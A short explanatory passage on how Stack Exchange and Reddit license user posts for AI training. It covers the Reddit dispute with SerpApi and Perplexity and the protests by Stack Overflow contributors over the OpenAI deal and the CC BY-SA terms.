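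Stack Exchange can't sell exclusive rights to text that its users have already licensed to everyone. Its customers are probably paying for convenient, up-to-date access and less legal risk. Reddit has more control over its posts if it can keep scrapers out. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit may have lost income because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence when it could use SerpApi's tool. In a SerpApi press release (2026), the company's founder, Julien Khaleghy, accuses Reddit of trying to make money from what millions of people posted freely.

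The contributors don't receive a share of this licensing income. When Stack Overflow announced its OpenAI deal, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The company restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. Later in 2024 it began asking people who downloaded its public archive to confirm that they wouldn't use it to train language models. Some contributors objected that CC BY-SA doesn't allow extra restrictions. They had agreed to free reuse with credit, but the company was restricting the free copies while selling access to the same answers.
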